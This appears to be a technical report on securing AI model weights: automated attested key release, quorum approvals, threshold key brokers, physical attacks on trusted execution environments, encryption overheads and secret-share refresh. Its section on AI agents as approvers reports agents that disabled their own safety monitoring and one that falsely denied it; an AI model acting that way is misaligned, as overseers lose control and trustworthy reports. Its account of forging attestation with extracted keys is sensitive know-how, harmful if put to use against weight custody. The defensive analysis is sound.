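Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest. If each unexpected restart had waited an hour for a quorum to approve decryption, the run would have taken more than 17 extra days.

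Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one every 2.6 hours. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At the smaller job's rate per server, there would be only one every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute figure implies that failures grow faster than the cluster. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network links alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

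At 80 restarts a day, requiring three approvers means 240 approvals. If each approver spends five minutes checking a request, that takes 20 hours of staff time a day, spread across day and night. The delay would be a bigger problem than the staff time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes at this scale. With a restart every 18 minutes, that can leave only eight minutes for training, and an eight-minute wait for approval would use all of it.

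A single failure can also lead to several key requests if the job is retried. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. The cluster's software automatically retried failed jobs, typically every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 chains of retries, or about six per chain, and only a third of the chains succeeded. A system that releases keys has to tolerate such bursts without treating each one as an attack.

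Meta's solution to slow restarts creates a different problem for key custody. The cluster trains several replicas of the model in parallel, and when a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. The returning GPUs copy the current checkpoint directly from GPUs in the other replicas. They don't need the data key because they never read the encrypted files, so a key service would receive no request. A developer who uses this method must check each replacement machine before it joins the cluster, as strictly as if it were requesting the key.

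Serving also needs frequent decryption. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, runs its models on more machines by day than by night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when it used a peak of 278 machines and an average of 226.75. At some point at least 52 machines must therefore have been out of service, and each had to load a model again before returning.

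Software makes these changes without human approval. Under one common rule, which *SageServe* (2025) uses as a baseline, the software measures utilisation whenever a request arrives, adds capacity above 70% and removes it below 30%. Starting a new copy of a model from scratch took up to 241 seconds in *CoCoScale* (2026), so a five-minute approval would more than double the wait.

Operators avoid such cold starts where they can. The baseline in *CoCoScale* keeps idle copies ready, and *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes switching between models within seconds. If a machine does this by keeping several models decrypted in memory, an intruder on that machine can reach all of them, including idle ones.

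### Automated release, step by step

A key broker can handle these releases automatically by checking each machine's attestation. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in trusted execution environments, published an open specification for this called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says WCM "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). It is for developers whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure.

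Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The builder is the company that made the model, and the custodian operates the key broker. A release runs as follows:

1. The builder and the custodian both sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements, which are fingerprints of the serving software, and the hardware evidence a machine must supply.
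2. The custodian pins the manifest at the broker, so a machine can't bring a manifest of its own, even a validly signed one.
3. A serving machine asks the broker for a challenge, a random value that works only once.
4. The machine creates a short-lived key pair. Its processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and the new public key. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
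5. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether the manufacturer has revoked any, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
6. The broker encrypts the model's key to the machine's public key and sends it.
7. The machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing old evidence. Encrypting the released key to the machine's public key stops an attacker from forwarding another machine's genuine evidence and reading the reply.

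The last step is weaker than it looks because it relies on the serving program to stop and wipe the key. The program also needs a clock that the machine's operator can't turn back. Siddique notes that a change of state in Python code doesn't prove that the key has left memory. The program must also clear the decrypted weights from GPU memory.

OPAQUE supplies 91 test cases, all of which pass, covering manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. Pogorelec points out that they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in a single Python process with a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the demonstration released the key for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one. These tests show that the decision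 logic works, but not that a real chip produces trustworthy evidence or that the key stays secret on its way to the chip.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that wrote the specification, which is still a preview.

NVIDIA's reference design uses the same kind of check but divides the work differently. As NVIDIA describes it, the model's owner sets the release policy, while a separate key-release authority keeps the list of expected measurements, configures the key service and audits its releases. The platform operator starts the machines but never receives the keys and can't decide which machines are acceptable.

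WCM requires two signatures on the policy, while NVIDIA separates the people who run the system. In either design, an attacker who controls a broker that holds a whole key can release that key regardless of the policy.

### What people should decide

With a quorum-signed list like the one suggested earlier, machines can apply one human decision hundreds of times a day. People should also approve any export, meaning any release of weights to a machine not on the list.

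| Decision | Who makes it | Typical frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new version of the serving software | Quorum of people | Every few weeks |
| Change the models, sites or limits in the policy | Quorum of people | A few times a year |
| Export a checkpoint | Quorum of people, after a delay | Rarely |
| Release a key to a machine that meets the policy | Key brokers | Up to hundreds of times a day |
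| Renew a machine's authorisation | Key brokers | Thousands of times a day |
| Suspend new releases after an alert | Any approver or broker | When needed |
| Resume releases | Quorum of people | After each suspension |

One person can suspend releases, but resuming them takes a quorum because doing so by mistake could give a thief the model. A mistaken suspension only delays new machines.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend using a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same program, to connect a measurement with source code that people can review. Two approvers can then each build the program on separately managed computers and compare their results with the measurement they are about to sign. If both results match that measurement, the approvers can concentrate on whether the source code is safe. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its own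 software matched across 5,948 files, so this is possible for a program of moderate size.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest writing a program that can load and run many models. Such a program rarely needs to change, so the approvers have fewer versions to review and more time for each.

Each approval should expire. Otherwise an intruder could start an old version of the software with a known flaw and still receive the key, because that version's measurement would remain on the list.

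This division suits serving better than training. Researchers may change their training code several times a day, and all of that code can read the weights. A quorum could approve a stable base system for the training cluster, but it couldn't review every experiment. The developer would have to rely more on controls around the cluster, such as limits on outbound bandwidth.

### Leases, limits and emergencies

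Suppose a developer serves a model from 500 machines. Each machine gets a four-hour lease on the key and renews it every hour, which makes 12,000 renewals a day. To renew, the machine answers a new challenge, and the broker extends the lease without unwrapping the data key again.

If the broker fails, staff have at least three hours to repair it before any machine's lease expires. If the quorum withdraws its approval of the software at noon, the last machine should stop by 4 p.m. A 24-hour lease with hourly renewal would allow 23 hours for repairs, but a machine whose software was just found to be vulnerable could keep running for a day. A shorter lease does not stop an intruder who has already copied the key.

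Rate limits need similar care, because a limit that leaves room for busy days can also leave room for theft. Say 60 machines leave the service each night and return in the morning, and ten more restart during the day, so the broker normally makes 70 releases a day. A limit of 150 allows for a busy day, but it doesn't protect the served model, because a thief needs only one release. If the developer has 40 archived checkpoints under the same broker, a thief could open all of them without reaching the limit.

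The broker should therefore count different checkpoints as well as releases. It could let each machine open only its assigned model, and require a quorum before the whole cluster opens more than two different checkpoints in a day. An intruder who took over a serving machine would then get one model instead of 41.

A daily limit could also let an intruder stop new machines from starting, by sending enough requests to use up the allowance. A separate limit of ten requests an hour for each machine would contain this and still allow a retry every 11 minutes, as on Lablup's cluster. When the cluster reaches its overall limit, the broker should refuse new releases but continue renewals, so that machines already serving the model keep running.

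Emergencies usually involve a mismatch between the machines and the policy. Suppose an urgent firmware update changes every machine's measurement, and the machines restart overnight before the quorum has approved the change. None of them can get the key, so the service goes down as they restart.

The developer can prepare by keeping the previous version available and its approval valid, and by updating a few machines first. If people must act, an on-call rota helps more than a lower threshold. If being on call raises each member's chance of answering within an hour from 60% to 90%, the chance that at least three of five members answer in that time rises from 68% to 99%.

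The emergency approval can require as many people as an ordinary one but cover less, for example one model at one site for 24 hours. If attestation stops working, the quorum can still send the key to a few named machines, but it should treat that as an export.

### Several brokers, each with a share

A single broker that holds the whole key-encryption key is as attractive a target as the cloud administrator in the earlier AWS example. The developer can remove that weakness by using threshold decryption. Suppose five brokers each hold one share of a threshold ElGamal key, and any three can unwrap a data key:

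1. The serving machine asks three brokers for a challenge each.
2. It creates a short-lived key pair and hashes the public key together with the three challenges. Its hardware signs evidence that contains this hash and the software's measurement.
3. The machine sends the evidence, the public key, the challenges and the wrapped data key to all three brokers. Each recomputes the hash, confirms that it includes the broker's own challenge, and checks the request against a policy that the human quorum signed.
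4. Each broker computes a partial decryption with its share, encrypts the result to the machine's public key, and attaches a proof that the result is correct.
5. The machine combines the three results and obtains the data key.

An attacker who takes over one or two brokers can ignore the policy on those brokers but still can't unwrap a data key. A broker's administrator can't relax the policy on the other brokers, because each broker checks the quorum's signatures itself.

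The arrangement can also make the service more reliable. If each broker is unavailable 1% of the time, a single broker is down for more than three and a half days a year. If failures were independent, three or more of five brokers would be down together for about five minutes a year. Brokers in the same data centre, or with the same faulty update, would be down together for much longer.

The five brokers therefore need different administrators and, as the Chainflip theft suggests, preferably different software. A developer might run two brokers itself, place one with each of two cloud companies, and give the fifth to an outside auditor, so that no single organisation controls three.

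Polygon, a blockchain company, offers a related precedent from cryptocurrency. It keeps its customers' wallet keys inside a trusted execution environment, and independent organisations operate the policies of the key services that protect those keys. Polygon says that neither it nor its administrators can use a customer's key alone. This divides control of the policies among organisations, which is different from giving each one a share of the key.

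Adding brokers does not help if the evidence is false or the approved software is unsafe, because every honest broker will then release its part of the key.

### When approved software leaks the weights

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique notes that if the approved program has a function that exports weights, it still has that function after attestation. A programmer may have added the function for debugging, or an attacker may have inserted it through the tools that build the program.

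Ordinary bugs are harder to exclude. An intruder might take control of the serving program by sending a request that exploits a flaw in it. The measurement usually records what the machine loaded at startup, so the evidence can still look correct afterwards, and the machine can keep renewing its lease.

The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the program small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also recommend letting every stakeholder audit the source code. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to go further and publish the full serving software behind its Model Vault product. Cohere wants outside auditors to confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. Auditors could also check for code that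 exports weights.

Attackers can also search published code for flaws, and a careful audit can still miss one. The policy should therefore also restrict where the machine can send data. NVIDIA includes allowed network paths in what the parties agree on before a model runs. A serving machine needs to send out text, which is far smaller than the weights, so an attempt to export a whole model would stand out.

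### Physical attacks on the chips

In 2025 three groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its trusted execution environment:

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, gained access to memory protected by Intel's SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, in servers with DDR4 memory.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server, also with DDR4 memory.
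- TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, extended such attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and other secret keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. They also used the Intel keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's evidence.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said physical security can reduce the risk.

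Extracting an attestation key is worse than breaking into one server. Whoever holds the key can sign false evidence that an unprotected computer is running the approved software. Pogorelec explains that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the key. All five brokers would accept the same forgery and send their partial decryptions to the attacker. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

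If the brokers accept any genuine Intel server, an attacker could use a key extracted from a machine they bought, without entering the developer's data centre. Brokers should therefore accept only individual machines on a signed list, and only over the developer's own network. An attacker would then have to get past the guards and cameras to extract a key from one of those machines.

These measures work best for a developer that runs its own data centres, and help least where the customer owns the building and the server, which is the situation WCM is designed for. A developer that doubts a customer's honesty or physical security can't rely on attestation alone, and it may be safer not to send that customer the weights of its most valuable models.

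### Careless approvers

People become less careful when they see many similar requests and almost all are legitimate. In a 2006 review of research on hospital software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. Many of the warnings were unhelpful, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

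Attackers can exploit the habit. In 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one.

A quorum reduces the risk of approving a bad request only while its members check independently. If each of three approvers misses 10% of bad requests, all three miss 0.1% of them. If the approvers grow less careful as the task becomes routine, and each misses 50%, all three miss 12.5%. The rate is higher still if each approver assumes that the other two have checked.

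Automating routine releases is the best remedy, because it cuts 240 approvals a day to perhaps one a week. A developer can also measure how careful its approvers are by occasionally sending a false request that can't release a real key. But an approver who catches 20 false requests in a row could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### AI agents as approvers

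An AI agent doesn't get bored, can answer at any hour, and can read every line of a software update. It could also build the program, compare the measurement, and explain unusual changes to the human approvers. The question is whether its approval should count towards the threshold.

A recent case suggests that an AI agent shouldn't approve key releases. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An approver that read its instructions so loosely might release a key because someone had told it to get a service running again, and the developer couldn't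 rely on the approver's account of what it had done.

Agents are also less independent of each other than people are. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake, and a misleading request that deceives one will probably deceive the others. Whoever administers the agents may be able to change all their instructions at once. Suppose a developer adds two such agents to a 3-of-5 group, making it 3-of-7. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each person and a 5% chance of compromising both agents together, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to 1.2%, because an attacker who controls the agents needs to compromise only one person.

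An agent would also have a conflict of interest in deciding some requests, such as those to export its own weights or change the software that monitors it. Even if the agent has no wish to evade control, the developer would struggle to prove that.

An agent can safely have the power to object to a release. A release would then need approval from three of the five people and no objection from the agent. A compromised agent could block a release but couldn't help to authorise one. If the agent objected wrongly, four of the five people could overrule it.

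Agents that operate the cluster need firmer limits. They may restart jobs, add machines and install approved software, all of which can trigger key requests that the brokers check. They shouldn't be able to edit the brokers' policy, raise the rate limits or switch off the logs. Given the incidents at OpenAI, instructing them not to isn't enough. The brokers should accept such changes only with signatures from hardware keys that people must touch to use.

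## What does encryption cost in training and serving?

Each time a broker releases a key, the machine that receives it has to read and decrypt terabytes of weights. Decryption adds little time on modern processors. Encrypted links to the GPUs and badly written loading software add much more, and the shortcuts engineers take to save time can leave unencrypted copies of the model on the machine.

### How large the files are

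A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB in BF16, a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. A full training checkpoint takes up 14 TB, or 14 bytes per parameter. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the checkpoint holds the two-byte weights, a more precise four-byte master copy of each parameter, and two four-byte running averages per parameter, called moments. *LLMTailor* (2026) also reports that a full checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights.

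Some developers store fewer bytes per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that omit the two-byte weights, because software can rebuild them from the master copy. That leaves 12 bytes per parameter, or about 2 TB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The Muon optimizer keeps one moment instead of two, which saves another four bytes for each parameter it trains, according to the size formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025).

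Models in service can be much smaller than their training checkpoints. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but takes up 805 GB, or about four bits per parameter.

### Encrypting in chunks

Software usually encrypts such files with AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption. It hides the data and produces a 16-byte tag that lets anyone with the key detect a change. AES-GCM encrypts a series of counter values to make a random-looking stream of bits, then XORs the stream with the data. The counter has only 32 bits, so a very long message would reuse part of the stream. NIST's standard therefore limits a message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB, according to *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM*, a change to encryption software. A 2 TB model needs at least 30 messages, and a 14 TB checkpoint needs at least 204.

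In practice the chunks should be far smaller. A loader shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it would have to hold an entire 64 GiB chunk in memory before using any of it. Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* recommends 1 MB segments for most uses. At that size, a 14 TB checkpoint has about 13 million chunks, and their tags add only 0.2 GB.

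A training machine could encrypt a checkpoint as follows:

1. It creates one data key for the checkpoint. For each file, it draws a random value and hashes it with the data key to get a separate file key. It stores the random value with the file.
2. It cuts each file into chunks and gives every chunk a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. The nonce contains the chunk's position and a mark that says whether it is the last one.
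3. It encrypts each chunk and stores the result with its tag.
4. It lists the hash of every encrypted file in a manifest, adds the checkpoint's name, and signs the manifest.

If someone moves a chunk within a file, its nonce no longer matches and decryption fails. If someone cuts off the end of a file, the loader doesn't find the chunk marked as last. The manifest reveals whether a file is missing or has been replaced with an older version.

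Reusing a nonce with the same key is a serious mistake. If a job encrypts two hourly checkpoints with the same file keys and nonces, both get the same keystream. A thief who XORs the two encrypted files cancels out the keystream and learns exactly which bits changed between the checkpoints. The thief may also be able to forge tags. This could happen if a job crashes while saving and restarts its chunk numbering from zero. Drawing a new random value for every attempt to write a file prevents this reuse.

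The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signed manifests, which NVIDIA uses to sign each version of its models. The machine should verify the signature before it opens any file. According to *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026), loading a file in PyTorch's default format can run code hidden inside it. A substituted file could therefore attack the machine that holds the data key.

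Chunks also help when a training job resumes on a different number of GPUs, because each machine can decrypt only the parts it needs. *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026) proposes a common format for chunks that software can decrypt in any order. A second draft, *SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026), adds an envelope that can require several credentials in sequence, like the nested envelopes described earlier. Neither is a finished standard. NIST is also revising the GCM standard, and says one design it is considering would need much stricter limits on message length and on the amount of data encrypted under each key. Small chunks and separate file keys would make these limits easier to meet.

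### The cost on the processor

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured AES-256-GCM at about 13.9 GB per second on one core of a recent Intel server processor. At that speed, one core decrypts 2 TB in about 2.4 minutes. A 100-gigabit network link delivers at most 12.5 GB per second, so one core can decrypt the files as fast as they arrive.

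Encrypting a checkpoint takes even less time because the work is spread over the whole cluster. If 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each save a 14 TB checkpoint, each server encrypts 11.2 GB, which takes one core 0.8 seconds. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline* describes asynchronous saving, in which training resumes once the data is in the host's main memory and the host writes it to storage in the background. The host can also encrypt the data in the background, so the GPUs needn't wait for encryption.

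Actual software can be much slower. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added encryption to Safetensors, a popular file format for weights. It gives each tensor (a block of weights) its own key and encrypts those keys with a master key. A signed header holds the encrypted keys, which add only about 0.25 KB per tensor.

Zhu, Li and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Saving an encrypted model took about 60% longer on average than saving an unencrypted one. For the largest model, encryption raised the loading time from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library, and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, a program for serving models. Once loaded, encrypted models generated text almost as fast as unencrypted ones.

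The cipher caused little of this delay. When the researchers timed the loading of one 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 13.5% of the time, copying the encrypted data to another part of memory took 45%, and converting the result for use in Python took 41%. The 32-billion-parameter model is about 66 GB, which one core could decrypt in under five seconds at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. Better software could therefore remove most of the delay.

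The vLLM comparison also exaggerates the slowdown. The test server had an ordinary hard disk, which couldn't have delivered 66 GB in eight seconds, so the unencrypted files were probably already in memory. If both versions had been read from disk, each read would have taken minutes. The published results don't give the time needed to fetch a key from a remote broker.

CryptoTensors makes two compromises that a developer of valuable models might not want. It leaves the header readable so that existing tools can index the file, which reveals every tensor's name and shape, and therefore much of the model's architecture. It also allows partial encryption. Encrypting a random tenth of the tensors added only about 5% to saving time, but a thief would get the other nine-tenths of the tensors and could try to retrain the encrypted ones.

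### The cost on the GPU

Encrypting stored files doesn't slow a model once it is running, but protecting the weights while they are in use can. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU isolation described earlier, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and between GPUs. The table gives the slowdown relative to the same hardware with this mode off.

| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
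| Serving on one GPU, unmodified software | B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Serving on one GPU, modified software | B200 | About 1% less output |
| Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | B200 | About 3% less output |
| Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | B200 | 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs, BF16 | B200 | 11–13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | B200 | 24% more time |
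| Serving while swapping models | One H100 | 31–41% less output |

The B200 figures are from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. In their tests, each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and encrypting the links between GPUs cut bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The unmodified serving software was slow mainly because the GPU had to stop after every step while the host copied back the new tokens. Moving that copying to a separate thread removed most of the penalty, although the two single-GPU tests used different models.

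The H100 figure comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which tested repeatedly loading and unloading models. Output was 45% to 70% higher without confidential computing, mainly because encryption slows the transfer of weights to the GPU. Keeping each model loaded avoids this slowdown.

Earlier estimates of the slowdown in training were much higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average. For GPT-2 XL, sending data in larger batches reduced the slowdown from 42 times to three times. But NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption between GPUs in software. The B200 measurements used NVIDIA's own encryption and are a better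 guide to current hardware.

Asad and Grunseid measured a 13% slowdown on a single server with eight GPUs, a figure that may not hold for 10,000 GPUs. With confidential computing on, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Large training runs exchange data between servers constantly, and their slowdown could be much larger.

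### Where the time goes when a replica starts

Suppose a developer starts a new copy of a 2 TB model on two servers with eight GPUs each. Each server fetches half the model over a 400-gigabit link and decrypts it on 16 cores, each at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured.

| Stage | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the files | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Request the data key | None | About 0.2 seconds |
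| Decrypt | None | 4.5 seconds, mostly during the fetch |
| Copy to the GPUs | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds, or 12.5–36 seconds with confidential computing |
| Start and prepare the serving software | A minute or more | A minute or more |

The range for copying comes from the two speeds Asad and Grunseid report for the encrypted link, about 10 and 3.5 GB per second. Extra processor cores don't help because only one core at a time can encrypt data for each GPU.

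Preparing the software is often the longest part of start-up. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured start-up time of 74 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, of which loading the weights from a local disk took only seven. The server spent most of the rest compiling the model and working out how much GPU memory to set aside.

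Loading matters more for larger models. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model spent 58 of 107 seconds in the stage that reads the weights and copies them to the GPU. Models with more than 400 billion parameters took around 300 seconds to start. Distance from storage also matters. On the commercial platform described in *HydraServe* (2025), fetching weights from remote storage was the longest stage, even for a 7-billion-parameter model.

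The key request takes the same time for any size of model because the brokers handle only a 32-byte data key. Suppose the serving machine contacts three of the five brokers at once, with round trips of 5, 40 and 90 milliseconds. It waits 90 milliseconds for the last challenge and another 90 for the last partial decryption, a total of 0.18 seconds. The calculations take about a millisecond. A single broker with a 90-millisecond round trip would take just as long, because it also has to send a challenge first. Compared with using a single nearby broker, threshold decryption adds a fraction of a second to a start that takes minutes.

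This holds only if the machine asks for one key per checkpoint. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has tens of thousands of tensors. If each had its own key and the machine requested 30,000 keys one after another, the requests would take an hour and a half. The brokers should unwrap a single data key, which the machine can use to derive or unwrap the others.

Decryption could become a bottleneck as loading gets faster. In tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, standard loaders took 45 to 117 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the hardware link could have moved the weights in about 1.2 seconds. Their system copied the model from GPUs that already held it to other GPUs in 0.32 seconds. Decrypting the 805 GB of files with 16 cores would take 3.6 seconds, so operators who want the fastest start have a reason to keep decrypted weights in memory.

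### Unencrypted copies

Kim and colleagues' system saves time by having the first server that loads a model put the weights in a pool of memory that every server in the cluster can read directly. If those weights are unencrypted, an intruder on one server may be able to copy models that the server has never run. Local disks and shared pools should therefore hold only encrypted weights, and the decrypted weights should stay in the protected memory of the machine that needs them.

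Many of the usual debugging tools don't work under confidential computing, so an engineer with an urgent fault to fix may want to copy the weights to an ordinary machine. NVIDIA says that confidential computing blocks standard debuggers attached to a protected program, and Asad and Grunseid found that it also disables detailed GPU profiling. A test model with the same structure but random weights is enough to reproduce many faults. If a fault appears only with the real weights, copying them to an ordinary machine is an export and needs the approval of the human quorum.

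Evaluation and fine-tuning spread weights to more machines, sometimes without anyone opening a file. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every training step. As with Meta's replicas, these transfers bypass the brokers, so the developer has to check the receiving machines separately and encrypt the network link. Many evaluations need only the model's answers, so the team running them can send questions to a protected server without receiving the weights or the key. A job that needs the weights should get the 2 TB model without the 12 TB of data structures used in training.

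Fine-tuned and quantized versions of a model contain nearly everything of value in the original, so each needs its own data key and approval rules at least as strict as the original's. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the model faster to steal. At four bits per parameter, a 2 TB model shrinks to 500 GB, and a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in 67 minutes instead of four and a half hours. The conversion program should encrypt its output as it writes and record which model it came from. Otherwise an engineer may save the smaller file to an ordinary storage folder without the original's protections. Converting a training checkpoint for a different number of GPUs can also produce a complete second copy, which needs the same treatment.

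When a program fails, the operating system can write the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can find the cause. This crash dump may include the data key and any weights in the host's memory. A trusted execution environment doesn't protect them if the operating system inside it writes the dump to an unencrypted disk. Machines that handle weights should save only a short error report by default. If engineers need full dumps, the machine can encrypt them with a public key whose private half is under quorum control. The operating system can also move data from memory to disk when memory runs short, so the developer should turn that feature off or encrypt the disk space it uses.

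These rules will miss some copies, so the developer also needs to search for them. An unencrypted Safetensors file starts with a readable list of tensor names and shapes, which a program can look for on all of the developer's disks and storage accounts. Searching for unusually large files can help find weights saved in other formats.

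## How are keys changed when the encrypted files run to terabytes?

A developer can choose among four operations to change the key to a checkpoint, and only re-encryption modifies the encrypted files. The table compares them for a 14 TB training checkpoint.

| Operation | What changes | Data moved | Which thief it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refresh | Every holder's share | A few kilobytes | One who has fewer than k shares and is collecting more |
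| Resharing | The holders, and the threshold if desired | A few kilobytes | A former holder who looks for partners among the new holders |
| Re-wrapping | The key-encryption key | A few kilobytes | One who has the old key-encryption key but no wrapped data keys |
| Re-encryption | The data key and every encrypted byte | 14 TB read and 14 TB written | One who has the old data key but not the files |

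### Refreshing the shares

Shares that never change give a thief years to collect them. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, showed how holders can replace all their shares without changing the key or rebuilding it. Their method adds a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0 to the one that hides the key. This changes the shares but leaves the key as it was:

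1. Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree at most k − 1 whose value at zero is zero.
2. Each holder privately sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that person's number.
3. Each holder adds all the values, including their own, to their old share.
4. Each holder erases the old share and the values.

In the earlier example, the key is 7, any two of three holders can rebuild it, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. Suppose the holders pick 2x, 5x and 8x.

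| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value from holder 1 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from holder 2 (5x) | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Value from holder 3 (8x) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The three polynomials add up to 15x, which is 4x modulo 11, so the hidden line changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 7x. The new shares of holders 1 and 3 still give the key, since 7 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 51 ≡ 7. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100 ≡ 1, which is wrong. The thief can't correct the result, because all eleven possible keys fit those two shares equally well.

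This protection depends on holders erasing their old shares and the values used to update them. If holder 3 keeps the values 6, 4 and 2, a thief can subtract them from the new share to recover the old share, 5, and combine it with holder 1's old share. A nightly backup of holder 3's device could also preserve the old share. Barker and Barker warn that simple deletion may not obliterate a key, and that a key kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in". They note that frequently updated shares can reduce burn-in.

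The holders must also replace the keys that protect their messages to each other. Otherwise a thief who has copied holder 1's share and decryption key can read the values 5 and 8 that the others send. The thief then needs only holder 1's own value, 2, to update the stolen share from 10 to 3. In the full protocol, each holder creates a new communication key pair in every period and signs the new public key with the old private key. If a thief uses the stolen key to announce a different public key, the others see two conflicting signed messages and know that someone has compromised that holder.

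A dishonest holder could destroy the key by dealing 1 + 2x instead of 2x, which would change the key from 7 to 8. Feldman's check on shares prevents this. With g = 2 and P = 23, holder 1 publishes 2² = 4 as a commitment to 2x. Holder 3 receives 6 and confirms that 2⁶ and 4³ are both 18 modulo 23. If holder 1 had used 1 + 2x, holder 3 would have received 7, and the check would have failed because 2⁷ is 13 modulo 23, not 18. The group leaves out the polynomial of any holder who fails the check.

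The same idea can restore a lost share. Suppose holder 2's device fails after the refresh. Holders 1 and 3 each pick a random polynomial that is zero at x = 2, say 2(x − 2) and 3(x − 2). Each holder adds the values of both polynomials at their own x to their share. This turns 3 and 6 into 9 and 0, which they send to holder 2. The line through these points is 8 + x, which equals 10 at x = 2, and that is holder 2's lost share. At x = 0 the line equals 8 instead of the key, so holder 2 doesn't learn the key.

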